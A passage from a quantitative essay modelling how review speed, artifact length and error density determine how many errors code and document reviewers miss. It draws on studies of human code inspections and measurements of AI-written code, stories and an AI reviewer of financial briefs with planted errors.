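These reviewers finish a 500-line artifact in half the budgeted time and stop, leaving five errors. How many of those they would catch in the other two and a half hours depends on how their attention works. If a second reading were independent of the first, it would catch half of the five errors and leave 2.5, as on the exponential curve. If detection were proportional to time spent, as in the Coast Guard's upper bound, a second reading would catch all five.

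In the practical version of his cost model, Wagner uses a linear relation, which he assumes approximates the other forms well enough. The probability of missing a defect falls linearly as reviewers spend more time, whereas in McCann's model detection falls linearly as they read faster. In Wagner's model, reviewers find a fixed number of errors per hour until none are left, so doubling the length of an artifact that already exceeds their capacity does not change the number they find. In McCann's model, doubling the length lowers that number once reviewers go faster than about 440 lines an hour.

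### What the choice of curve changes

The table gives U for the running example. Every curve except McCann's catches half the errors at 200 lines an hour.

| Detection curve | 500 lines | 1,000 lines | 2,000 lines | 4,000 lines | Growth exponent at 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate proportional to speed (McCann's slope) | 0.75 | 3 | 12 | 48 | 2 |
| Exponential (random search) | 2.5 | 10 | 28.3 | 67.3 | 1.69 |
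| Exponential with a 70% ceiling | 3.6 | 10 | 27.0 | 64.9 | 1.50 |
| Easy and hard errors mixed | 3.3 | 10 | 26.7 | 64.0 | 1.50 |
| Careful reading until time runs out | 5 | 10 | 30 | 70 | 1 just below, 2 just above |

McCann's numbers are lower because his reviewers find more errors at 200 lines an hour, and the difference shrinks as the artifact grows. His straight line, redrawn through the common point with m = 0.0025, gives 2.5 undetected errors at 500 lines and 10 at 1,000, the same as the exponential curve. At 2,000 lines it gives 40, which is every error in the artifact, so a line that fits well below the common point can be useless above it.

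The other four curves are within about 12% of each other at 2,000 lines and 9% at 4,000. At 500 lines the largest value is twice the smallest, and at 250 lines it is eight times the smallest, with 0.3 undetected errors on the exponential curve and 2.5 for the careful readers. The curves are close on long artifacts because U is near its upper bound δL there, whatever the curve's shape. They differ on short artifacts because they reflect different assumptions about whether patient reading catches nearly every error.

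The formulas show what happens at the extremes:

| Detection curve | Undetected errors U | Speed sensitivity s(v) | Errors found as the artifact gets very long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate proportional to speed | δmL²/H, up to δL | 1, then 0 | none beyond 6,667 lines |
| Exponential | δL exp(−v0H/L) | v0/v | approaches 13.9 |
| Exponential with ceiling c | δL(1 − c + c exp(−v0H/L)) | v0/v times the detectable share of misses | approaches 17.5 |
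| Easy and hard errors mixed | δL²/(L + 200H) | 200/(200 + v) | approaches 20 |
| Careful reading until time runs out | δL/2, then δL − 10 | 0, then 100/(v − 100) | stays at 10 |

None of these curves allows the rate of discovery to rise with time, as it would if reviewers needed time to understand a passage before they could see anything wrong with it. Lijo tests how his results change under Weibull curves, where the rate rises with a shape parameter of 2 and falls with 0.5. If half the errors are still caught at 200 lines an hour, the growth exponent at 1,000 lines is 2.39 for the rising rate and 1.35 for the falling one. At 2,000 lines, U is 33.6 and 24.5, a wider spread than in the table.

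Lijo's rule that the time people spend checking a draft should grow with the logarithm of the error rate fails for both curve shapes. His finding that people who trust an AI too much check no more and let through no fewer errors doesn't depend on the curve's shape. Likewise, undetected errors grow at least linearly with length on any curve where detection falls with speed, but the exact exponent at a given length depends on details that can't be determined from a single measured detection rate.

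### Telling the curves apart

A single detection rate fits all the curves, but measuring the same kind of work at two speeds can rule some of them out. The simplest test is to double the speed. If the miss rate is proportional to speed, it doubles. On the exponential curve it becomes its own square root, because

exp(−v0/2v) = √exp(−v0/v)

Reviewers who miss 4% of errors at one speed would miss 8% at twice that speed on the straight line and 20% on the exponential curve. If they miss 15% at the first speed, doubling it would raise the miss rate to 30% on the straight line and 39% on the exponential curve.

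The test cannot distinguish the straight line from the exponential curve if reviewers start by missing 25% of the errors, because twice 25% and the square root of 25% are both 50%. Below 25%, the exponential curve predicts more misses, and above 25%, the straight line does. From 50%, the straight line predicts that reviewers miss every error.

With mixed difficulty, doubling the reading speed doubles the odds of a miss (the ratio of missed errors to caught ones), so a 15% miss rate becomes 26% and a 50% miss rate becomes 67%. With a ceiling on detection, the square-root rule applies only to misses of detectable errors. Starting from a 50% miss rate, both predictions are close to the exponential one, so telling the curves apart takes a lot of data. At 400 lines an hour, the exponential curve gives a miss rate of 71% and the mixed curve gives 67%. Separating these two rates by two standard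 errors takes about 525 errors, even if the miss rate at 200 lines an hour is known exactly. At 0.02 errors per line, that is about 26,000 lines and 66 reviewer hours.

Slower reading makes it easier to tell the curves apart. Suppose an experimenter plants 50 errors and gives reviewers an hour for every 50 lines. The exponential curve predicts about 3 misses, the mixed curve 10, the curve with a 70% ceiling 15, and the careful-reader model 25, assuming those readers still go at 200 lines an hour and don't use the extra time. At the running example's error density, the experiment takes 2,500 lines and 50 reviewer hours. It clearly separates the exponential curve from the rest, but 10 and 15 misses are close enough that chance could make the mixed and ceiling curves hard to distinguish. Planting the errors more densely would save hours, but reviewers who keep finding errors may start to read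 differently.

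## Measured detection rates at different review speeds

The doubling test needs the share of errors reviewers caught at two different speeds. Most companies record only the number of defects found, the number of lines read and the time taken. The most useful numbers on the share caught come from programmers who reviewed their own work in a training course.

### Programmers reviewing their own code

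In the Personal Software Process course, professional programmers write ten programs and log their time and defects. They review their own designs and code before compiling and testing, so the later steps reveal many of the defects that the reviews missed. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analyzed two sets of these programs, one of 371 and one of 246. Programmers who read at 200 lines an hour or slower caught nearly two thirds of the defects in their designs and more than half of those in their code. Review speed still made a significant difference after the analysis controlled for each programmer's ability.

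Paulk's earlier dissertation, *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality* (2005), used the same kind of data, from about 600 reviews of C code and 330 of C++ code. He modeled the share of defects caught as a function of review hours per thousand lines, programmer ability, program size and time spent coding. Each extra hour per thousand lines raised the share by 2 to 4 percentage points, depending on the language and whether he excluded outliers. On average, programmers who reviewed more than 200 lines an hour caught 42% to 44% of the defects in their own code, while slower reviewers caught 52% to 55%.

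The running example's assumption that reviewers catch half the errors at 200 lines an hour is therefore close to what these programmers did, but its slope looks too steep. The speed sensitivity s is the review hours per thousand lines times the gain in detection rate per hour, divided by the miss rate. At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer spends 5 hours on a thousand lines. With a gain of 3 percentage points per hour and a miss rate of 50%, s is 5 × 0.03 / 0.5 = 0.3. The growth exponent is then 1.3, or between 1.2 and 1.4 over Paulk's range of slopes, compared with 1.69 on the exponential curve.

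The table uses his slopes to estimate miss rates at half and twice that speed, starting from a 50% miss rate, and compares the estimates with the curves from the previous section.

| Lines per hour | Misses on Paulk's slopes | Exponential | Easy and hard errors mixed | 70% ceiling | Careful reading until time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30–40% | 25% | 33% | 36% | 50% |
| 200 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
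| 400 | 55–60% | 71% | 67% | 67% | 75% |

At 100 lines an hour, the slopes agree with the curves that include hard or undetectable errors but not with the other two. At 400 lines an hour, they predict fewer misses than any of the curves. However, the fit is a straight line in hours, which cannot hold for very fast reading, because extrapolating it to zero hours implies that programmers catch 30% to 40% of their defects without looking at the code. The real detection rate must fall more steeply at some speed, possibly by 400 lines an hour.

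The averages for the fast and slow groups give a similar estimate. In the C programs, the fast group missed 58% of defects and the slow group missed 48%. The exponent between the two is 1.3 if the fast group read twice as fast on average, and 1.1 if it read four times as fast.

These estimates are uncertain for several reasons. Speed and the other three factors together explained only 8% to 10% of the variation in the share of defects caught. Many reviews caught either none of the defects or all of them, as expected when a program has only a few. If programmers logged their review times carelessly, logging mistakes would flatten the fitted slope, and the true exponent would be higher. The totals also leave out defects that nobody found, as Fagan's did. And an author who misunderstood the assignment when writing a program will probably misunderstand it again when reviewing it, so an extra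 hour of review might help another reader more.

Paulk also had data from two working projects, and they agree less well. In a pilot project with five programmers and 15 modules, each extra hour of individual code review per thousand lines raised the share of defects caught by only 0.9 points, based on 14 reviews. The other project maintained a system that had to be highly reliable, and its organization held the top rating in a widely used scheme for grading software processes. In 162 formal inspections there, teams that went faster than the recommended limit of 250 lines an hour caught 72% of defects, while teams that kept to the limit caught 61%. The difference could be chance (p = 0.10), but it is in the opposite direction from what we would expect if slower review were better. Paulk suggests that the organization had so many other checks that a weakness in one made little difference.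 The teams may also have slowed down for the code that was hardest to inspect.

### Defects found per line in industrial reviews

Companies rarely know how many defects their code contained before review, so they report how many reviewers found per thousand lines. That figure is the defect density multiplied by the detection probability, so it falls when either one falls.

In a ten-month study that ended in May 2006, 50 Cisco developers on three continents reviewed every change to a conferencing product, completing 2,500 reviews of 3.2 million lines. Smart Bear, the vendor of the review software, analyzed the results and summarized them in an article on the website CMCrossroads. The number of defects found per thousand lines dropped sharply when a review covered more than 200 lines. It was also lower when reviewers read quickly, and Smart Bear concluded that anyone going faster than 1,000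 lines an hour probably wasn't looking at the code. Reviewers found about 15 defects an hour.

If reviewers found a steady 15 defects an hour, they would find 75 per thousand lines at 200 lines an hour, 37.5 at 400 and 15 at 1,000. The lower end of the running example's table has the same pattern. The Cisco figures would be good evidence that the detection rate is inversely proportional to speed if the reviews differed only in speed.

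The summary leaves out most of the method. In *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, Conley goes through the company's full chapter on the study and reports that the analysts did not fully trust the defect counts in their own database. They read the discussions from 300 randomly chosen reviews and counted as a defect any code change that would not have happened without the review. The average was 32 defects per thousand lines, but in 61% of the 300 reviews the reviewers found nothing. When reviewers went faster than 450 lines an hour, 87% of reviews had a below-average number of defects per line. This figure is less impressive than it seems, because every review that found nothing is below average, so at least 61% of all the sampled reviews were below average.

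The study had no control group, and it concluded that light, tool-based review works as well as formal inspection, which suited a company that sold such a tool. The counts may still be right, but 300 reviews is a much smaller basis than 2,500.

Some Cisco authors added comments to guide reviewers through their changes, and reviewers found hardly any defects in those changes. Smart Bear thinks the authors noticed and fixed their own mistakes while writing the comments. Conley suspects the comments made reviewers less critical. Either effect would reduce the number of defects found per line.

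NASA's records cover more kinds of work. In *Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters*, Shull and Seaman (2008) collected 2,529 inspections from 81 projects and tested the agency's advice on how many pages a team should cover per hour of meeting. Only 627 had the data for this comparison. Teams within the recommended range found 13.8 defects on average, while the others found 6.5. They also found more defects per page but fewer per hour of effort, which is consistent with diminishing returns to slow reading.

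That result comes almost entirely from the older inspections. Before 1995, the averages were 15.6 and 7.4. In the later inspections they were 4.4 and 4.1, a difference that could easily be chance, and only 23 of those inspections had kept to the range. NASA derived the recommended range from its own inspections in the early 1990s, so the older data probably include some of the inspections the range was based on. An earlier analysis had found a benefit in the later data too, but it disappeared when Shull and Seaman corrected figures from some NASA centers that had recorded the length of a meeting multiplied by the number of people in it. Shull and Seaman had also not yet separated teams below a recommended range from teams above it, so the 489 inspections that broke the page rule may include some that were too slow.

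In *Evaluating a Causal Model of Review Factors in an Industrial Setting*, Laitenberger, Leszak and colleagues (1999) analyzed 340 reviews from a Lucent development center in Nuremberg (145 of specifications, 94 of designs and 101 of code). In all three groups, the hours that reviewers spent preparing alone mattered more to the number of defects found than the size of the artifact did. In the code reviews, an increase of one standard deviation in preparation went with an increase of 0.56 standard deviations in defects found (both on a logarithmic scale), while the direct effect of size was 0.13 and not statistically significant.

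The reviewers at Lucent also didn't spend much longer on larger artifacts. In the code reviews, an increase of one standard deviation in size went with an increase of only 0.29 standard deviations in preparation. The median code component had 1,450 lines, and the median code review took 8 person-hours, including the meeting, usually with three reviewers. If a typical component got the typical effort, each reviewer read more than 500 lines an hour. A fixed review budget was a reasonable simplification for this organization.

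Laitenberger and colleagues report "ceiling effects" throughout, meaning that extra hours or pages revealed fewer and fewer additional defects. They fitted power curves, which flatten but never stop rising, so their results do not show a detection ceiling, a limit beyond which reviewers cannot find the remaining defects.

### When length is on both axes

Three patterns in the Cisco results cannot all be exactly true. Reviewers found about the same number of defects per hour whatever the size of the change, and Conley also reports that their reading speed had no clear relation to size. Defects found per line equal defects found per hour divided by lines read per hour, so the number per line should not have depended on size either, but it fell sharply above 200 lines.

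Chance could account for much of that fall. Suppose reviewers find an average of 32 defects per thousand lines at every change size, and the count in each review follows a Poisson distribution. In 20-line changes they find an average of 0.64 defects, and they find none in just over half of the changes. A single defect in a 20-line change is a rate of 50 per thousand lines, and the changes in which reviewers find something average 68 per thousand, about twice the true rate. In 400-line changes they find an average of 12.8 defects, and about two thirds of these changes have rates between 23 and 41 per thousand lines. On a scatter plot, the short reviews would reach far above the long ones, although reviewers were equally effective at every size. An analyst who left out the reviews that found nothing, or who followed the upper edge of the plotted points, would see effectiveness appear to fall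 with length.

The number of lines appears on both axes, as the size of the review and as the divisor in defects per line. Laitenberger and colleagues raise this problem with Christenson and Huang's earlier finding that the variance of defect density is inversely proportional to code size. For a Poisson count with λ expected finds per line, the variance of the count in L lines is λL. Dividing the count by L divides its variance by L², which leaves λ/L, so Christenson and Huang would have found their pattern even if size had no effect on reviewers.

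Plots of defects per line against reading speed have the same fault, because speed is lines divided by hours. Suppose a reviewer reads 200 lines in an hour and finds six defects, which is 30 defects per thousand lines at 200 lines an hour. If the change also contains 200 program-generated lines that nobody needs to read, the same hour is recorded as 15 defects per thousand lines at 400 lines an hour. Across reviews that differed only in the number of such lines, defects per line would halve with every doubling of speed, even though reviewers found a steady six defects an hour. NASA's comparison of defects per page with pages per hour is open to the same objection.

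This problem mostly does not affect the PSP figures, because their outcome is the share of a program's defects that the review caught, which is calculated without the program's length. Miscounting the length would still make the review speed wrong, but random miscounts would flatten the slope rather than create one.

### Reviewers choose their own speed

In all of these records, the reviewers or their managers decided how long to spend, and some of their reasons also affect how many errors reviewers find.

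Recorded review speed includes the time spent writing up defects, so finding more defects makes a review slower. Suppose a reviewer reads 400 lines an hour and needs four minutes to describe each defect. A 200-line change with eight defects to report takes 62 minutes, for a recorded speed of 194 lines an hour. With only two defects to report, it takes 38 minutes, and the recorded speed is 316. The slower review found four times as many defects per line, although the reviewer read both changes at the same speed.

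NASA advises keeping inspection meetings under two hours, but Shull and Seaman found that the 36 inspections that ran longer turned up 23.6 defects on average, against 7.1 for the 644 that kept to the limit. Longer meetings may give people more chance to find defects, but teams with more defects to discuss probably also took longer. The same uncertainty applies to preparation time in the Lucent data. Laitenberger and colleagues quote an earlier team's call to measure how the defects found affect the time spent, but their own model only includes the effect of time on defects, so it cannot separate the two effects.

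Time spent is even harder to interpret in a study of security defects in Chromium OS, an open-source operating system. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) compared 516 reviews that caught a security defect with 374 that let one through. Longer reviews were more likely to have caught the defect. But the study measured review time from the start of the review until the change was merged or abandoned, including nights, weekends and waiting. Catching a defect also lengthens the review by itself, because the reviewer sends the change back and the measured time includes the wait for a new version.

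In Paul and colleagues' study, the number of directories a change touched was the strongest predictor of whether reviewers caught a defect. The odds ratio was 0.76, so reviewers were less likely to catch a defect in a change that touched more directories. Such changes also had more files and more changed lines. The three measures were so closely related that the model included only one of them, and any of them could be responsible for the effect. Reviewers may have gone through the large changes too quickly, or the changes may have been harder to understand at any speed.

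The 516 caught defects and 374 missed ones do not yield a detection rate, because Paul and colleagues searched for the caught ones in review comments and the missed ones in the bug tracker, and their ratio depends on how thoroughly each place was searched. Comparisons between kinds of defect are more informative. Reviewers caught all 53 uses of dangerous functions, which anyone who knows the list can spot from a line or two, but only 9 of 81 failures to check input properly. The search terms for the caught defects included the names of several dangerous functions, which must have helped find those cases. Even so, the gap is wide enough to support the idea that errors are a mixture of easy and hard ones, and some of the hard ones may have been impossible to see without running the code.

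Letting reviewers choose their own speed can also hide an effect of speed. Reviewers who slow down for difficult code may miss more errors in their slow reviews than in their fast ones, which would make speed look harmless or even helpful. Careful people may also both read slowly and be good at finding errors, which would make speed look more harmful than it is. The PSP analyses account for ability, so this second problem is smaller there than in the industrial records. None of the studies can account for all of these influences, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

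### Recommended speed limits

Recommended limits on review speed differ by a factor of about five. The University of Washington lecture slide *Inspection rate* gives 125 statements an hour for individual preparation and 90 to 125 for the meeting. Course slides from UT Dallas allow 100 to 150 lines of code an hour, or two or three pages of requirements. The PSP limit is 200 lines an hour, and the highly reliable project in Paulk's data used 250. Smart Bear recommends staying below 300 to 500 lines an hour and reviewing at most 400 lines at a time, for no more than 60 to 90 minutes at a stretch.

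On the running example's exponential curve, reviewers would catch 79% of errors at 90 lines an hour and 24% at 500, so the choice of speed limit would matter a great deal. With Paulk's gentler slopes, going from 100 lines an hour to 500 saves eight hours per thousand lines and lowers detection by 16 to 32 percentage points.

None of the data has a speed at which review suddenly stops working. Paulk looked for the best speed in his scatter plots and found no clear one. He suggests setting the limit for each person, or from the cost of repairing a defect later. This treats the limit as an economic choice, much like McCann's 91 lines an hour. A limit of 200 lines an hour would then suit one kind of work and be too strict or too loose for another.

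These limits also count hours differently. The Washington slide estimates that inspecting 500 statements can take 40 person-hours in all, or 12.5 statements per person-hour. That is a tenth of the speed the same slide recommends, because several people read every statement more than once.

### Fixing the effort in advance

If an experimenter sets the pace, reviewers' own reasons for reading fast or slowly no longer affect the results. In the Lucent experiment, Porter et al. randomly assigned the size and number of inspection teams, but not how fast they read. Other professions offer better opportunities to control reading speed. A hospital could run the doubling test directly by asking radiologists to read one set of scans at their usual pace and a similar set at twice that pace, provided that someone knows which scans contain a finding. If the radiologists missed 10% of findings at their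 usual pace, they would miss 20% at double speed if misses are proportional to speed, 18% on the mixed-difficulty curve and 32% on the exponential one. About 60 findings would be enough to distinguish 20% from 32% if the 10% were known exactly.

A patent office also imposes a review speed when it cuts the hours its examiners get per application, though the outcome is harder to interpret. If examiners grant more patents when they have less time, they may be missing reasons to refuse, but nobody has a list of the applications they should have refused.

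Lijo fixed the reviewer's effort in one part of his experiment on financial briefs. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed 25 briefs at each of four levels, with 0, 1, 3 or 9 look-ups per brief. Each brief had nine figures, one of which Lijo had deliberately made wrong. The model caught 0%, 32%, 48% and 100% of the errors, respectively.

Under a fixed budget, cutting the look-ups to a third affects coverage the same way as tripling the length of the brief. When look-ups fell from three to one, the miss rate rose from 52% to 68%, a growth exponent of 1.24. When they fell from nine to three, it rose from zero to 52%, and the exponent is infinite because the starting miss rate is zero. On the exponential curve, tripling the effort cubes the miss rate, so a 68% miss rate with one look-up should become 31% with three. The observed rate was well above that at 52%, but with only 25 briefs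 at each level, chance could explain the gap. Lijo's statistical comparison slightly favored the exponential curve over a straight line. His fitted curve predicts detection rates of 28%, 62% and 95% with one, three and nine look-ups.

The experiment cleanly measures the effect of checking fewer lines, but people speed up differently. A look-up reveals whether a figure is right, and in a related part of the experiment the reviewer corrected the error all 20 times it looked up a line that exposed it. With fewer look-ups, it left more lines unchecked. People who read faster still pass their eyes over every line, but they notice less, and they can get tired or misread the source. The reviewer resembles a careful reader who stops when time runs out, except that it chose where to look. Its single look-up landed on the incorrect figure about twice as often as a random one would have. It was also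 much better at catching a figure copied from another company, which left a duplicate in the brief, than at catching other kinds of error. Lijo tested one model on one kind of brief with planted errors, and he warns that the results do not apply directly to people.

In another part of the experiment, he influenced the reviewer's effort without setting it directly. He made 30% of the drafts wrong but told the reviewer in some runs that only 3% were. In those runs it made about seven fewer look-ups per brief than when it knew the true rate, and errors got through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none. Human reviewers who trust an author may also check less. Their reviews would be fast and find few errors, partly because trusted authors make fewer and partly because the reviewers didn't look, and the company's records wouldn't distinguish between the two causes.

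## How errors per line enter the result

The tables so far use 0.02 errors per line at every length. If the true density were 0.04, every value of U would double. Reviewers of 1,000 lines would miss 20 errors instead of 10, and reviewers of 2,000 lines would miss 57 instead of 28. U would still grow 2.8-fold between the two lengths, so the growth exponent would not change. In the logarithmic form of the equation, ln δ is a constant that moves the curve up or down without changing its slope.

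Halving the number of errors per line halves U at a given length, but it doesn't double the length a team can review for the same U. With 0.01 errors per line, five hours of review leave 10 undetected errors at about 1,560 lines, not 2,000, because the miss rate rises with length.

### How many errors per line

Published densities for human-written code range from about 1 to 80 errors per thousand lines. Much of that variation comes from differences in what people counted and when they counted it.

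The highest figures are for code that nobody has checked yet. McCann cites Capers Jones's figure of 50 defects per thousand lines of new code and gives 80 for repairs. He gets the 80 from the 8% of fixes that go wrong, but an 8% failure rate equals 80 defects per thousand lines only if every fix is one line long. If fixes averaged five lines, the density would be 16, well below the figure for new code.

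The lowest figures are for finished software. *The Impact of Module Attributes on Project Defect Density* (Shah and Morisio, 2012) groups 54 student, open-source and closed-source projects by size and reports group averages of 1.2 to 6.2 defects per thousand lines. It counts only defects found after release, when the projects' own checks had already removed many others, so these figures are closer to U/L than to δ.

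The number of errors per line also depends on which errors are counted. In *An Analysis of Code Defect Injection and Removal in PSP*, Vallespir and Nichols (2012) examined the defects that programmers introduced while coding in the Personal Software Process course. On average, 40% were syntax errors such as typos and wrong punctuation, so a count that excluded them would be much lower.

Recent measurements of AI-written code mostly count warnings from automatic checkers. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares GitHub code whose comments credit an AI tool with older human-written code from the same projects. CodeQL, a program that searches code for suspicious patterns, raised 10.0 alerts per thousand lines of AI-generated code and 13.6 per thousand lines of human code. Nearly half of the alerts in both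 groups concerned unused or ineffective code, which may do no harm. High-risk alerts were almost equally frequent in both groups, at about 0.5 per thousand lines. Developers had already accepted all this code into their projects, so these figures are weak evidence of what a reviewer finds in a fresh AI draft.

One type of warning can account for the difference between two defect counts. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), automatic checkers found 429,247 defects in a collection of human-written Python code, more than in the code from OpenAI's model. Without one common type of warning, the human total falls to about 227,000, roughly equal to the model's.

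### When density changes with length

Suppose that density follows a power of length:

δ(L) = δ₁ (L/1,000)^α

Here δ₁ is the density at 1,000 lines, and α (alpha) is the percentage by which density rises when length rises by 1%. With α = −0.5, an artifact four times as long has half as many errors per line. Because ln δ now varies with length, a 1% rise in length changes U by a further α%, so the growth exponent is 1 + α + s(v).

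Undetected errors therefore grow faster than length only if s(v) is greater than −α. If error density falls with length, the share of errors that reviewers miss must rise fast enough to offset the fall. At 2,000 lines, reviewers in the running example read 400 lines an hour, and s is 0.35. With α = −0.5, the exponent is 1 − 0.5 + 0.35 = 0.85, so undetected errors grow more slowly than length, and an artifact 10% longer would have about 8% more of them.

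The table shows the running example with three values of α, all with 20 errors at 1,000 lines.

| Lines | U, α = −0.5 | Exponent | U, α = 0 | Exponent | U, α = 0.3 | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3.5 | 1.89 | 2.5 | 2.39 | 2.0 | 2.69 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.19 | 10 | 1.69 | 10 | 1.99 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.85 | 28.3 | 1.35 | 34.8 | 1.65 |
| 4,000 | 33.6 | 0.67 | 67.3 | 1.17 | 102 | 1.47 |
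| 8,000 | 51.9 | 0.59 | 146.7 | 1.09 | 274 | 1.39 |

With α = −0.5, the exponent falls below 1 at about 1,390 lines, where reviewers reach 277 lines an hour. This crossing point depends on the detection curve. Paulk's data gave a smaller s of about 0.3 at 200 lines an hour, which would already put the exponent at 0.8 at 1,000 lines.

For very long artifacts, s goes to zero on all the curves considered earlier, and the exponent approaches 1 + α. The earlier argument that superlinear growth can only be transitional assumed that errors per line were constant. If α stays positive, total errors grow faster than the artifact's length, and so do undetected errors.

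### Why longer work might have fewer errors per line

Some errors arise in each piece of work regardless of its length. For example, a programmer has to declare a new class (a unit of code in languages such as Java) and connect it to other classes, and can make mistakes in doing so whatever the size of the class. Suppose a class has on average one such error plus 0.01 errors per line. A 100-line class then has 2 errors, or 0.02 per line, and a 1,000-line class has 11, or 0.011 per line. α is −0.5 at 100 lines but only −0.09 at 1,000, so errors per line depend less on length as classes get longer.

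McCann found a steadier decline in two Java projects. One was a grant-management system for the Space Telescope with about 500 classes, and the other was a server called Jetty with about 300. He plotted revisions per statement against class size on logarithmic scales. The slopes were −0.51 and −0.61, so revisions per statement fell roughly as one over the square root of size. With the slope of −0.51, a class of 100 statements had about 9 revisions and a class of 1,000 had about 27. Size accounted for 41% of the variation in one project and 54% in the other.

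He tentatively attributes this to authors rereading a class whenever they edit it. Someone who adds ten methods one at a time and rereads the whole class each time reads the first method ten times and the last one once. This would make density fall with size, but not as a square root. If each reading caught a fixed share of the errors, only the last few methods would still have many, and density in large classes would fall almost in inverse proportion to size.

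Revisions are a doubtful measure of errors. McCann had no defect counts for Jetty and says he assumed that revisions would behave like defects. But programmers also revise code to add features or tidy it up. One revision can also fix several errors, and this is more likely in a long class, so revisions would undercount errors there. A logarithmic plot cannot show a class with zero revisions, and leaving such classes out would make short classes look worse than they are.

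Plotting density against size again puts size on both axes, because density is errors divided by size. Rosenberg warned in 1997 that density therefore appears to fall with size even when the number of errors is unrelated to size. Malaiya (2020), in *Module Size & Defect Density*, objects that density really does fall in this case, in inverse proportion to size. Both points are fair. McCann's slopes are about halfway between −1, the slope when errors are unrelated to size, and 0, the slope when density is constant, but mistakes in measuring class size would push them towards −1.

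Studies that counted defects disagree about the sign of α. Shah and Morisio cite some in which density rose with module size, some in which it fell and some with no clear relation. In one study of 362 Ada modules, density rose with size only above about 161 to 250 lines. In Shah and Morisio's own data, large projects had fewer defects per line than small ones. Their group averages give an α of about −0.3 for closed-source projects, −0.6 for student projects and −0.7 for open-source ones. They point out, however, that developers may test large projects more rigorously, which would lower the number of defects counted after release.

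Even a reliable α for classes might not apply to an artifact under review. A 4,000-line change could consist of 20 classes of 200 lines each. If the change grows because the author adds classes of the same size, density doesn't change, whatever the slope on McCann's plots. His slopes would matter only if the classes got longer.

### Why longer work might have more errors per line

Parts of a long document can contradict each other, and the number of pairs that could do so grows with the square of the document's length. *No More Free Lunch* (2026) classes the search for contradictory pairs of claims as a task that grows this way. One of its tests has 56 claims from medical research, which make 1,540 pairs, only three of them contradictory.

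If every pair of lines had the same small chance of conflicting, conflicts would add a term bL² to the number of errors. With k errors that come with the artifact whatever its length and a ordinary errors per line, the total is

k + aL + bL²

and α is (bL² − k) divided by this total. It is negative for short artifacts and positive for long ones, and density is lowest where L = √(k/b). A study could therefore find either sign, depending on the sizes it covered.

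Suppose the 20 errors in the 1,000-line artifact consist of 4 fixed errors, 14 ordinary ones and 2 conflicts. An 8,000-line artifact would have 4 fixed errors, 112 ordinary ones and 128 conflicts. Reviewers would miss 224 of these 244 errors, compared with 147 at constant density, and the exponent would be 1.59 instead of 1.09.

The quadratic term probably overestimates errors for most work, because most pairs of lines are unrelated. If each line depends on about five others regardless of the document's length, conflicts grow only in proportion to length. Conflicts can also outnumber mistakes. If a date is wrong on one page and right on ten others, there are ten contradictory pairs but only one line to correct.

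AI-written fiction provides a test of the quadratic term. Wan and Chen (2026) argue in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* that consistency gets harder faster than length grows, because each new passage has to agree with everything before it. They had two AI models write stories of 10,000 to 100,000 words, using either a running summary of the plot or a more detailed record. An AI judge then listed the contradictions in roughly the last 10,000 words, checking them against the whole story. If contradictions grew with the number of pairs, the last 10,000 words of the longest stories would have about 19 times as many as a 10,000-word story. The increase was between 6% and 41%, which corresponds to an α of 0.03 to 0.15. With the running summary, contradictions per 10,000 words rose from 9.2 to 11.8 for one model and from 6.7 to 9.4 for the other.

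Wan and Chen judged only the final stretch because an AI judge that reads a whole long story misses too much. When they tried whole-story judging with an earlier version of their system, contradictions per word fell by roughly 40% from 20,000 to 50,000 words and by another 40% from 50,000 to 100,000. These figures would give an α of about −0.6 to −0.7, close to McCann's slopes, but Wan and Chen attribute the fall to the judge's limits. An α estimated from found errors includes any fall in detection, so if the model also accounts for that fall separately, the same misses enter the exponent twice, with opposite signs.

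Other measurements of AI stories give different answers. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Stories* that the number of contradictions grew roughly in proportion to length, so α was near zero. The 21 systems they tested averaged between 0.1 and 3.7 contradictions per 10,000 words. In *ConWriter* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash without extra tools had 1.07 per 10,000 words in 3,000-word stories and 0.66 in 12,000-word ones. Wan and Chen's judge found about 6 kinds of contradiction per 10,000 words in stories by the same model. Such a wide gap on similar measures suggests that the judge, the instructions or the choice of stories affects the density more than length does.

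For factual text, α seems clearly positive. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, for biographies of 100 to 500 words and checked each fact against Wikipedia and web searches. The share of unsupported facts rose from 5.5% at 100 words to 9.5% at 500. For descriptions of things other than people, it rose from 1.9% to 3.1%. Both increases imply an α of roughly 0.3 if the number of facts per word stays the same.

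Early mistakes did not cause the later ones. When Zhao and colleagues put a wrong birth date in the first sentence of a biography, the rest was no less accurate. The model seems to have run out of facts it knew well. When it wrote 400 words each on a person's early life and career, 14.0% of the facts were unsupported, compared with 11.7% when it covered both in 400 words. A model writing code from a detailed specification may have no such shortage, so there is little reason to expect the same α there.

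Anyone who wants α for long AI-written reports or programs has to measure it on that kind of work. They could have the same system produce artifacts of 1,000 and 10,000 lines, then check 1,000 randomly chosen lines at each length, each against the whole artifact it came from, slowly enough to find nearly every error. If the short artifacts have 0.02 errors per line, an α of 0 predicts 20 errors in both samples, while an α of 0.3 predicts 20 in the sample from the short artifacts and 40 in the sample from the long ones. That difference is about 2.6 standard errors, so one pair of samples would usually distinguish the two values. Checking both samples would take 40 reviewer hours at 50 lines an hour, a speed at which reviewers catch 94% of errors according to the running example's curve.

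## Reading everything quickly or part of it carefully

A team with five hours to review more text than it can read properly could skim all of it or read part of it carefully. It could also spend more time on the lines most likely to be wrong, or split the hours between two people.

### The most that a budget can find

Reviewers find δL × p(v) errors. When they read everything once, L equals vH, so

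errors found = δH × v·p(v)

Density and hours are fixed, so the team can change only the product v·p(v), which is the number of lines covered in an hour times the share of their errors that reviewers catch. The largest value of this product limits how many errors the team can find in an artifact of any length. Once the team reaches that limit, each additional line adds δ undetected errors, or 0.02 in the running example.

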